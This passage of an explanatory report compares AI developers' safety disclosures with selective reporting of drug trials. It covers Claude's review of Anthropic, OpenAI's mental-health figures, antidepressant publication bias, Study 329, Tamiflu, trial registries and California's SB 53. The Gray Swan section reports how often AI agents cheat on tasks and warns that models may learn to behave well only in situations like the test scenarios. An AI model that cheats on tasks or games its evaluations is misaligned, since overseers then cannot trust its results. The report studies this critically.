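Anthropic instead published a review that Claude Mythos 5 completed in 24 minutes, with access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. Claude called the section candid overall, but objected that one part was more reassuring than the full record justified. It also criticised Anthropic for completely redacting an important incident that the company could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. Claude probably saw more internal material than METR did, but it was assessing the company that made it and chose its instructions.

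### OpenAI's mental-health figures

OpenAI had no comparable outside review for one of its most widely reported safety results. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), it said an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65 to 80% in conversations involving self-harm or suicide, signs of psychosis or mania, or unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT.

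OpenAI wrote the guides that define a satisfactory reply, with help from more than 170 clinicians it had recruited. It then estimated the improvement in ordinary use, ran an automated test on difficult conversations, and had clinicians grade more than 1,800 replies. The three methods gave quite different results. The table's reductions for the automated test are calculated from OpenAI's scores.

| Subject of conversation | Ordinary use, OpenAI's estimate | Automated test, compared with the previous GPT-5 | Clinicians' grades, compared with GPT-4o |
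|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 65% fewer | 89% fewer (from 73% to 8% of replies) | 39% fewer |
| Self-harm or suicide | 65% fewer | 61% fewer (from 23% to 9%) | 52% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 80% fewer | 94% fewer (from 50% to 3%) | 42% fewer |

These results don't contradict each other, because the clinicians compared the update with an older model and the conversations differed. But the clinicians, who were best qualified to judge, found the smallest improvements, and OpenAI put its own estimate for ordinary use in the headline. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time, so whether a reply is unsatisfactory is partly a matter of opinion.

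OpenAI also didn't say how common unsatisfactory replies were in ordinary use before or after the update. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. After the update, a million such replies would include 35,000 unsatisfactory ones in the first case and 3,500 in the second. Privacy is a good reason not to publish real conversations with people in distress, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI withheld the rates or the full grading guides.

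The day after OpenAI published the figures, Steven Adler, a former employee who had led product safety work there, challenged the company in the New York Times to prove that it had dealt with the problem. He was responding mainly to its chief executive, Sam Altman, who had said two weeks earlier that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental-health issues and would relax some of ChatGPT's restrictions. Adler noted that OpenAI had now estimated how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal planning, but had given no earlier figures for comparison. He wanted the company to publish such numbers regularly.

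OpenAI partly answered him in November 2025, when it began including tests on mental health and emotional reliance in its system cards, starting with GPT-5.1. Readers can use these to compare one model with the next, and a drop in the score would be awkward for the company. But OpenAI still designs and grades the tests, and because the test conversations are deliberately difficult, the scores don't measure how often a model replies badly in ordinary use.

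Journalists can test the product without OpenAI's permission. That same month the Guardian tried several prompts about suicidal thoughts on the updated model and published replies that worried mental-health specialists. Its reporters showed that the model still sometimes failed, but a handful of prompts can't confirm or refute a 65% reduction.

### A test that no developer chose

The security company Gray Swan compares developers on a test that none of them chose. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), launched in December, measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. The table's last column converts each rate into a number of scenarios. A model would have the same rate if it cheated every time in that many scenarios and never in the others, assuming that Gray Swan ran each scenario equally often.

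| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Equivalent number of scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 0.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | 2.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | 15.7 |

A slightly different test might have ranked the top three differently, because one or two scenarios could decide their order. The gap between them and the bottom two is much too large to depend on so few, because Grok must have cheated in at least 13 of the 25 scenarios. Google's two models are also far apart, which is a reason to judge a safety result by the model it covers and not by the developer's reputation.

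The tracker measures one kind of bad behaviour by the model itself. A model that rarely cheats could still be easy for criminals to misuse, and the tracker doesn't measure how well the developer monitors accounts.

Gray Swan sells security testing and protection for AI systems, so it benefits when customers worry about what agents might do. Its clients include AI developers. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired the board's safety committee. An OpenAI model came first. Kolter's connection to OpenAI doesn't make that result wrong, but it would be easier to trust if a tester without such a connection repeated it.

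A public ranking also gives developers a reason to train their models for the test. A lower cheating rate next year could mean that agents have become more honest, or only that they have learned to behave in situations like these 25. SecureBio guards against this in its biology tests by keeping some tasks entirely private and checking whether models do noticeably better on the ones it has shared.

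## How far has selective reporting distorted medical evidence?

Selective reporting means publishing some results and leaving out others because of what they show. Researchers can measure it in medicine because drug regulators hold trial results that never appeared in a journal. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the trials it intends to use in its application. The company must specify in advance what each trial will measure and how the results will be analysed. Afterwards it must report the results of those planned analyses and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians analyse independently. The FDA therefore holds results that the company may choose not to submit to a journal.

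### Antidepressants in the FDA's files and in the journals

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared FDA reviews of trials of 12 antidepressants with journal articles about the same trials. The team, led by former FDA drug reviewer Erick Turner, collected reviews of 74 trials with 12,564 patients, looked for an article about each trial, and wrote to the manufacturer when they couldn't find one.

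The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning that the drug clearly beat a placebo on the main outcome chosen in advance. Journals published 37 of these. The FDA considered the other 36 trials negative or questionable, and most of them never reached readers in that form:

- 22 did not appear in a journal.
- 11 appeared in articles that, in the researchers' opinion, presented them as positive.
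- 3 appeared as trials that had not succeeded.

In the published articles, 48 of 51 trials (94%) looked positive, but in the FDA's files, 38 of 74 (51%) were.

Unpublished trials and misleading articles contributed about equally to that gap. If the 11 misleading articles had agreed with the FDA, 37 of the 51 published trials (73%) would have looked positive. The unpublished trials therefore raised the figure from 51% to 73%, and the misleading articles raised it to 94%. Nine of those articles left out the disappointing main result, and the other two gave it less prominence than a better result on another outcome.

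Turner and colleagues also compared the size of the drugs' benefit in the FDA's data and in the journal articles. They divided the difference between the drug and placebo groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients' scores vary. The average effect was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the articles, so the articles made the drugs look about a third more effective. Each of the 12 drugs still beat placebo when the researchers combined all its trials.

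The exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69% across drugs, so a reader who knew only the average could not have corrected for it drug by drug. The articles gave little sign of which drugs were worst affected. Small trials often report larger benefits than big ones when results are reported selectively, but *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, a later analysis of the same data, found no visible sign of this pattern for any of the 12 drugs. Publishing every trial didn't fully prevent exaggeration either. All the trials of fluoxetine (Prozac) appeared in journals, yet the effect in the FDA's data was about 10% smaller than in the articles.

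Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had withheld the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them. They also did not count articles that covered several trials at once, so some trials they classed as unpublished had appeared in some form.

### What had improved by 2022

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The table's figure for the share of published trials that looked positive for these newer drugs is calculated from the paper's counts.

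| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Positive according to the FDA | 38 (51%) | 15 (50%) |
| Other trials that journals reported openly | 3 of 36 | 7 of 15 |
| Other trials presented as positive | 11 of 36 | 2 of 15 |
| Other trials that never appeared | 22 of 36 | 6 of 15 |
| Published trials that looked positive | 94% | 71% |
| Average effect, FDA data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
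| Average effect, journal articles | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Unsuccessful trials of the newer drugs were far more likely to be reported honestly than those of the older drugs, though about half still weren't. (The older figure is 4 of 37 in the 2022 paper, slightly different from the original count.) Most of the remaining selective reporting involved one drug, vilazodone. The FDA had seven trials of it, two positive and five negative, and only the two positive ones appeared in journals. The researchers found no selective reporting for the two newest drugs.

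The exaggeration of the drugs' benefit halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. It disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, but that restriction makes the exaggeration look smaller because the FDA approves the doses that did well. New rules on registering trials came into force between the approvals of the two groups of drugs. Turner and colleagues think the rules played a major part, but they accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the improvement anyway.

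Selective reporting can still occur. In November 2026 the physician Kevin Kennedy, in *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative*, wrote that a leading psychiatry journal had presented as positive a trial of the antidepressant Auvelity that the FDA had judged negative. Even when a regulator's records are available, someone has to be willing to read them, and Kennedy spent more than 200 hours on FDA documents, trial documents and legal filings to make the case.

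### Reboxetine: trials that nobody could read

Withholding trials had a much larger effect on the evidence for reboxetine, an antidepressant made by Pfizer. The German institute IQWiG, which assesses drugs for the country's health system, asked Pfizer for its unpublished trials. Pfizer supplied most of them only after IQWiG said in a preliminary report that it could not judge the drug's benefit without them.

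*Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression* (Eyding et al., 2010) analysed 13 trials with 4,098 patients. Data on 74% of those patients were unpublished. When all the data were included, patients on reboxetine were not significantly more likely to recover than patients on placebo, and they were less likely to recover than patients on competing drugs such as Prozac. The published trials alone had overstated the benefit over placebo by up to 115% and understated the harms.

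Other researchers had recently reviewed the published evidence and reached the opposite conclusion. PharmaTimes' *IQWiG analysis slams Pfizer’s antidepressant reboxetine* quotes two BMJ editors, who pointed out that those reviews had not combined all the evidence. The reviewers may have worked carefully, but they reached the wrong answer because their reviews covered only a quarter of the patients.

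### Study 329: new outcomes and hidden harms

SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, published its trial Study 329, which compared the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) with a placebo and an older drug called imipramine in 275 patients aged 12 to 18. Martin Keller and colleagues reported in 2001 that paroxetine was safe and effective.

Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, reanalysed the trial according to the company's original plan. That plan named two main outcomes and six secondary ones, and paroxetine was not significantly better than placebo on any of them. Depression scores fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with placebo. This difference of 1.6 points was smaller than the four points that the planners had said would matter to patients.

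The 2001 article reported significant benefits on four outcomes, none of them in the plan. According to the company's internal report, the four came from an "analysis plan" dated about two months before anyone learned which patients had received which drug. If that is true, choosing them was less suspicious than it looks. But Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for the document and never received it.

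The timing matters because anyone who examines enough outcomes will find a success by luck. By the usual standard, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than placebo on any one outcome. If the 28 outcomes in the company's report were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be 1 − 0.975²⁸, or about 51%. Outcomes in a depression trial overlap, so the real chance was lower, but still well above 2.5%.

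The article also obscured harm. It mostly described suicidal thoughts and behaviour as "emotional lability", a vague term for unstable moods. The number of affected patients depends on which account one reads:

| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 journal article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's internal report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
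| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

Some of the increase in the last row comes from counting events that occurred while patients were coming off the drugs. Le Noury and colleagues acknowledge that other reasonable choices would give different numbers, and they classed one imipramine case and one placebo case as only possible. But the company's report already listed more cases on paroxetine than the article did.

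GSK gave the researchers about 77,000 pages of anonymized patient records, but only through a remote computer system so awkward that effectively only one person could do the work. They checked the records of 93 patients, about a third of the total. At least 1,000 pages were missing. Even so, they found 23 side effects among paroxetine patients that the company had not copied into its summary.

The critics had interests too. Le Noury and colleagues disclosed that one of them had testified against GSK in lawsuits about paroxetine and that a law firm had paid another to analyse company documents. They published their data so that others could check their choices. GSK denied that the 2001 article was false or misleading, and Keller and several co-authors defended it.

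The journal left the article without a warning for more than two decades. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting Paxil for teenagers, and allegations that it had helped prepare a misleading article. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports that the journal first attached a warning in September 2025, weeks after a lawyer sued to force a retraction. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026), and the journal had still not finished its review.

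### Tamiflu: a conclusion that full reports overturned

Governments stockpiled Roche's influenza drug Tamiflu partly because it seemed to prevent serious complications. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, had accepted this claim based on an article that pooled ten trials. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that only two of the ten had appeared in journals.

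Cochrane's reviewers decided to stop relying on journal articles and asked for clinical study reports, the long documents that companies write for regulators. These contain the trial's plan, methods and detailed results. The reviewers took four years to obtain full reports for Tamiflu and a similar drug, Relenza, according to their paper *Neuraminidase inhibitors for influenza*.

*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) summarises the new review, which drew on 20 Tamiflu trials with 9,623 participants. The drug shortened adults' symptoms from an average of 7 days to 6.3. But the reviewers found no good evidence that it reduced complications or hospital admissions (U.S. Pharmacist, *How Effective Are Neuraminidase Inhibitors in Influenza?*, 2014).

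The argument continued after reviewers saw the full reports. Roche called their methods "often unclear and inappropriate", according to Pulse's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu*. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also disagreed with the review. *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* (Hanula, Bortolussi-Courval and colleagues, 2023) later combined 15 trials with 6,166 patients and again found no reduction in hospital admissions. However, its estimate for high-risk patients was too imprecise to rule out a benefit.

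### Whether sponsorship is itself a bias

These cases might be unusually bad. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, gives a broader view. It covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies had favourable results 1.27 times as often and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also appeared more likely to report favourable results on harms, with a ratio of 1.37, but the plausible range ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the true difference could be in either direction.

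Poor quality doesn't seem to explain the difference. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard checks, and better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who had received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that sponsorship introduces a bias that the standard checks miss. This may be because the checks assess whether a company ran its trial properly, and a company can run a proper trial against a weak competitor or an unsuitable dose. Another, innocent explanation for the difference is that companies tend to pay for large trials of products they already have reason to think will work.

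In 2013, after an earlier version of the review appeared, two researchers debated in Cochrane editorials whether reviewers should count industry funding itself as a risk of bias. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, argued that they should. Jonathan Sterne, a statistician, replied that funding can distort a result only through a specific fault, such as a missing outcome, and that reviewers should look for that fault.

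Sterne's approach is fairer to a company that has run a good trial, but reviewers can use it only if they have enough information to find the faults in the evidence. Reading the published articles on reboxetine more closely would not have revealed the missing trials. When readers have only the published articles, Bero's approach makes more sense, because the sponsor's name is one of the few relevant facts they have.

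### How far the comparison with AI developers goes

An AI developer controls its evidence much as a drug company does. The comparison works best for safety results, because a developer running a safety test, like a company running a trial, chooses a method and a measure of success and could have chosen others. METR needed Anthropic's unpublished material to find the missing answer in the staff survey, much as Le Noury and colleagues needed GSK's records to find the missing side effects. Developers also have a similar incentive to report selectively, since they benefit when their models look safe.

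Threat reports are less comparable to drug trials because a developer knows only about the misuse that someone noticed, whereas a drug company knows about every trial it has run, since someone had to plan it and recruit the patients. Threat reports are more like reports of side effects once a drug is on sale, when doctors report what they happen to notice and nobody knows how many other patients were affected.

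The direction of a threat report's errors is also harder to guess. Antidepressant makers wanted the benefit to look large, but an AI developer can gain from making misuse look rare or from making it look serious.

AI developers have a reason for secrecy that drug companies lack. A hacker can read a threat report and learn how the developer caught someone else, whereas publishing a trial of Tamiflu doesn't change how influenza behaves. GSK could protect the patients in Study 329 by removing identifying details, but doing the same for a misuse case would not be enough if the sensitive part is the method of detection.

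The most important difference from medicine is that no regulator holds a complete set of AI developers' safety tests or misuse cases. Turner and colleagues could compare 51% with 94% only because the FDA had a list that included trials regardless of their results. Without such a list, nobody can calculate how much better AI safety results look than they should. The antidepressant figure of a third can't be used as an estimate for AI, because it varied even between antidepressants.

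Medicine also has more time to correct its mistakes. The reanalysis of Study 329 came 14 years after the original article, and doctors could still use it because paroxetine was the same drug. METR's review came only months after Anthropic's risk report, but by then Anthropic already had a more capable model.

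## Did registering trials in advance fix the problem?

Registration has made selective reporting rarer and easier to catch but hasn't ended it. Researchers preregister a trial by describing it in a public database, called a trial registry, before anyone knows the results. The US government runs the largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. Le Noury and colleagues needed GSK's private documents to find out what Study 329 was meant to measure, whereas anyone can look up the plan for a properly registered trial.

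### What a registry entry shows

An entry on ClinicalTrials.gov describes the trial's purpose and design, who can take part, where it is running and whether it is still recruiting. It also names the organisation responsible for the trial (the sponsor) and lists the main measure of success (the primary outcome) and the secondary outcomes. The registry dates each entry and keeps the earlier versions, so readers can see what a sponsor has changed.

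Readers can use a trial registry to find trials that never reached a journal. A complete registry would have listed the five unpublished trials of the antidepressant vilazodone.

Readers can also check whether researchers changed what they were measuring. For Study 329, a dated public entry would have shown whether the researchers had chosen their four successful outcomes in advance.

### The editors' rule and the US law

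A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov but required registration only for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases, and not every sponsor complied. Scandals then increased the pressure for a complete register. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) mentions a $2.5 million lawsuit that GSK settled in 2004 over trial results showing that Paxil increased suicidal thoughts in children.

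In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a group that includes the leading medical journals, made registration a condition of publication. Researchers had to register a trial before enrolling participants, according to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, call this rule the key driver of registration. The rule was strong because companies had to register trials before they knew the results. To be able to publish their successful trials, they also had to register the ones that would fail.

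The editors' rule didn't require anyone to publish, so a company could register a trial and not report the results. A 2007 US law closed this gap in principle. It covers most trials of FDA-regulated products with a US connection, apart from the earliest safety trials. Sponsors must post results on the registry within a year of taking the last measurement of the primary outcome, whether or not a journal publishes them. People interpreted the law differently and were unsure which trials it covered until a detailed government rule took effect in 2017. The first results under that rule were due in January 2018.

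### Fewer successes among registered trials

The most striking evidence that registration helps comes from heart research. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing them, and none of the earlier ones.

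Chance is very unlikely to produce a drop that large, but other things besides registration also changed around 2000. The table shows tests of six other explanations. The success rates in its third and fourth rows are calculated from Kaplan and Irvin's counts and list of trials.

| Other explanation | Evidence | Could it explain the drop? |
|---|---|---|
| Later trials compared drugs with real treatments instead of placebos | 60% used a placebo before 2000 and 64% afterwards | No |
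| Companies, which favour positive results, became less involved | Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials | Unlikely |
| Early failures never appeared | 10 of 84 trials went unpublished; if all were early failures, the earlier success rate would still be 17 of 40 (43%) | A part at most |
| Later trials had harder goals, such as preventing deaths instead of lowering blood pressure | Among trials that measured illness or death, 7 of 14 succeeded before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards | No |
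| Ordinary heart care improved, so new treatments had less to add | Patients' outcomes did improve over the period | Possibly |
| The institute took more control of the trials | It was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside researchers initiated most of the earlier ones | Possibly |

The later trials' other results are the best sign that registration mattered. Twelve of the 25 showed a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to present those benefits as the main finding, 12 to 14 of the trials (48 to 56%) could have looked successful, close to the rate before 2000.

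However, Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry predated publication, which is a weak test. By their list, 12 of the 25 trials had started before the 1997 law created the registry. Researchers couldn't have registered those trials before starting them, though they may have done so before seeing any results. Kaplan and Irvin accept that their study can't show that registration caused the drop.

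Other fields should not expect such a steep fall either. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome, so 8% is low even for large trials.

The review by Lundh and colleagues left open whether sponsored trials do better because companies fund trials of better drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing psychiatric drug trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different funders. For example, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by its maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across all the antidepressants and antipsychotics in the study, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved in the trial.

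That difference shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials, so most of it came from selective publication. It was significantly smaller after the 2005 rule, and smaller among trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov than among other trials. Other transparency measures began in the same years, so registration may not have caused all of the improvement.

Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, looked for signs of selection in trial results. Among drug trials that researchers had not preregistered, the number of results jumped just past the 5% threshold for statistical significance. Nothing about a drug would produce a jump at that point, which suggests that researchers held back results that narrowly missed the threshold or adjusted their analyses until the results passed it.

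### Accepting papers before the results exist

Psychology journals have tried a stricter form of preregistration, called a registered report. Researchers submit their plan, and the journal reviews it and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. A disappointing finding then can't stop the study from being published.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

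The 96% is hard to believe as a record of what psychologists found. Even if every hypothesis had been true, the studies would have needed a 96% chance of detecting a real effect. The 44% is much easier to explain. If half of all hypotheses are true, and studies detect 80% of real effects and wrongly confirm 5% of false hypotheses, the share of positive results would be 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5%, or 42.5%.

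Scheel considers it plausible that less selective reporting explains some of the difference. The two groups of papers may also have tested different kinds of ideas. Researchers who doubt a hypothesis, perhaps because they are trying to repeat someone else's surprising result, have more reason to want guaranteed publication.

### What the leading journals let through

Registration exposes a changed outcome only if someone compares the registry entry with the article. In a project called COMPare, Goldacre's team at Oxford did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, they took the planned outcomes from the protocol (the trial's full plan) if a version dated before the trial began was public, and from the registry if not. They then searched the article for each outcome.

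All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline for reporting trials. CONSORT lets researchers change their outcomes if they say so in the article, so the team counted only undeclared changes.

The articles correctly reported 74 of the 97 planned primary outcomes (76%) and 55% of the 818 secondary ones. They also included 365 outcomes that the researchers had added without saying so, more than five per trial. Goldacre and colleagues found at least one problem in 58 trials (87%) and sent the journal a correction letter about each of those trials.

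| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| JAMA | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| BMJ | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |

The 87% figure overstates the problem, because one missing secondary outcome was enough to prompt a letter. Thirteen trials (19%) left out a primary outcome altogether, which is much more serious. The team didn't measure whether the changes made treatments look better. Eight earlier studies had examined this and found that switching outcomes favoured significant results in half of the trials.

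Annals defended itself by writing that prespecification is "not an altar at which to worship", since a plan can turn out to be mistaken. That is true, but CONSORT only requires researchers to declare changes to the plan. The New England Journal and JAMA said they had no room to print every outcome, although their articles included dozens of unplanned ones. The New England Journal also said that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, a task that took COMPare's trained reviewers between one and seven hours per trial.

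Annals argued more convincingly that registry entries are often vague or out of date. For one trial, COMPare found three different sets of planned outcomes in two registries and a protocol, all from the same period. Annals said it relied on protocols instead, but none of its five trials had a public one. The journal had stated that one protocol was available on request, but when COMPare asked for it, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential.

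COMPare was a party to this dispute, so its account of the editors' mistakes isn't neutral. But the team published its working for every trial, and the researchers and editors it criticised had a strong incentive to look for errors. The team knows of two errors among the 756 discrepancies it identified. Only The BMJ issued a formal correction about a trial's outcomes, and it did so for one trial.

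### Results that never arrived

Compliance with the 2007 law is easier to check, because the registry records completion dates and results in standard fields that a computer can read. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) identified 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 (41%), late for 964, and not at all for 1,523 (36%). The US government did worst, reporting 31% of its own trials on time.

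These gaps matter most if sponsors are hiding unfavourable results. If results go missing for reasons unrelated to what they show, doctors have less evidence, but what they have isn't biased. Marty Makary, the head of the FDA, said in April 2026 that companies were suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, a commentary on FDA law, think most failures to report have more ordinary causes, such as missed deadlines, staff turnover and sponsors that no longer exist.

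DeVito and colleagues found evidence for both explanations. Companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors, and sponsors with many registered trials did far better than those with few. This suggests that many of the failures are administrative. But among trials that missed the deadline, companies' trials were more likely than others to stay unreported, which is what we would expect if some companies were hiding bad news.

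Results missing from a trial registry may still be published elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* traced 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017. It found that 46% had results in the registry, but 81% had results somewhere within five years, mostly in journal articles. However, journals may have let through the kinds of changes that COMPare found.

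The record has improved slightly since 2019, if the available figures are comparable. The FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the law had no reported results, but King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the agency didn't say what period it had examined.

Late results also remain common for approved drugs. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that the average time to post results exceeded the one-year limit.

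Europe has a similar one-year deadline for posting results, and many sponsors there miss it too. According to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026), French companies and other private sponsors had posted results within three years for 69% of the trials they completed in 2021, and public bodies for 21%. European law also allows fines for missing the deadline.

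The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each overdue trial. For the 1,523 trials without results in 2019, that would have come to over $15 million a day. Before imposing a fine, it must send a preliminary notice, then a formal one, and then wait 30 days. By April 2026 it had sent 232 preliminary notices in 13 years and eight formal ones, according to Wicks and Clissold. The agency's list, *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, showed no fines in mid-2026.

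The FDA has chosen persuasion instead. In March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial* that the agency sent formal letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October. The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines had petitioned the FDA to do more. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* says the FDA agreed to publish its preliminary notices but refused to start imposing fines, citing its discretion. The group found that the few formal notices had mostly led sponsors to comply, so the threat of fines seems to work when the FDA makes it.

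### The parts that did the work

Registration works through six parts, and medicine has examples of what happens without each of them.

| Part | What it prevents | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| A complete list of trials | Failed trials vanishing unnoticed | Reviewers who judged reboxetine from journals missed about three-quarters of the patients |
| A date stamp | Researchers writing the plan after seeing the data | Researchers at the California universities registered only 64% of their trials in advance, so nobody can rule this out for the rest |
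| A named main outcome | Researchers promoting whichever measure succeeded | 7 of the 30 heart trials published before 2000 named no primary outcome |
| A deadline for results | Endless delay | Under the 2005 rule alone, a sponsor could register a trial and never report it |
| Someone who compares the record with the report | Undeclared changes | Leading journals published 365 added outcomes in six weeks |
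| A penalty | Sponsors ignoring the rules | Over a third of the trials due under US law had no results in 2019 |

The most effective penalty was editors' refusal to publish unregistered trials. An editor can check for a registration number in moments, and researchers badly want to publish, so researchers had good reason to expect the penalty and avoid it. The same editors imposed no penalty for switching outcomes, and researchers continued to do it. The FDA can impose large fines, but sponsors have had little reason to fear them.

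The deadline had some effect even without fines. DeVito and colleagues found that sponsors submitted many more results as the due date approached. The median time to submission was 424 days, only 59 more than the law allows.

Comparing the reported results with those the researchers had promised is the hardest part to keep going. COMPare planned to keep checking new trials but gave up because the work took so long and the journals rejected most of its letters. By contrast, the website that grew out of DeVito's study, the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, was still updating its list of overdue trials in November 2026. A program can tell whether a sponsor has posted results by the deadline, but COMPare needed people who understood each trial to make the comparison.

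## What does the law already make developers disclose?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all require developers to disclose some safety results, mostly as summaries. They also require developers to report the most serious incidents to officials, who keep the reports confidential. None of the three laws requires a developer to publish the misuse it finds.

### California

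The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It deals almost entirely with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

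Each company must publish a framework that describes how it tests for such risks and what results would lead it to act. When it releases a model, it must publish a transparency report summarising the assessments it made under the framework and their results. A system card can serve as this report. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

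These duties resemble preregistration, with the framework as the plan and the transparency report as the results. A developer that promised a test in its framework can't lawfully leave out an embarrassing result. But developers write their own plans and can make them vague. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer can also run tests outside its framework and publish only the flattering results.

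SB 53 prohibits "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A court would probably not punish a small error such as Anthropic's overstatement of its staff survey, which METR found in material Anthropic had supplied. OpenAI's figures on mental-health conversations and most claims about scams or propaganda fall outside the prohibition because they don't concern catastrophic risk.

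Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company with these duties. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Other employees still have California's general whistleblower protections.

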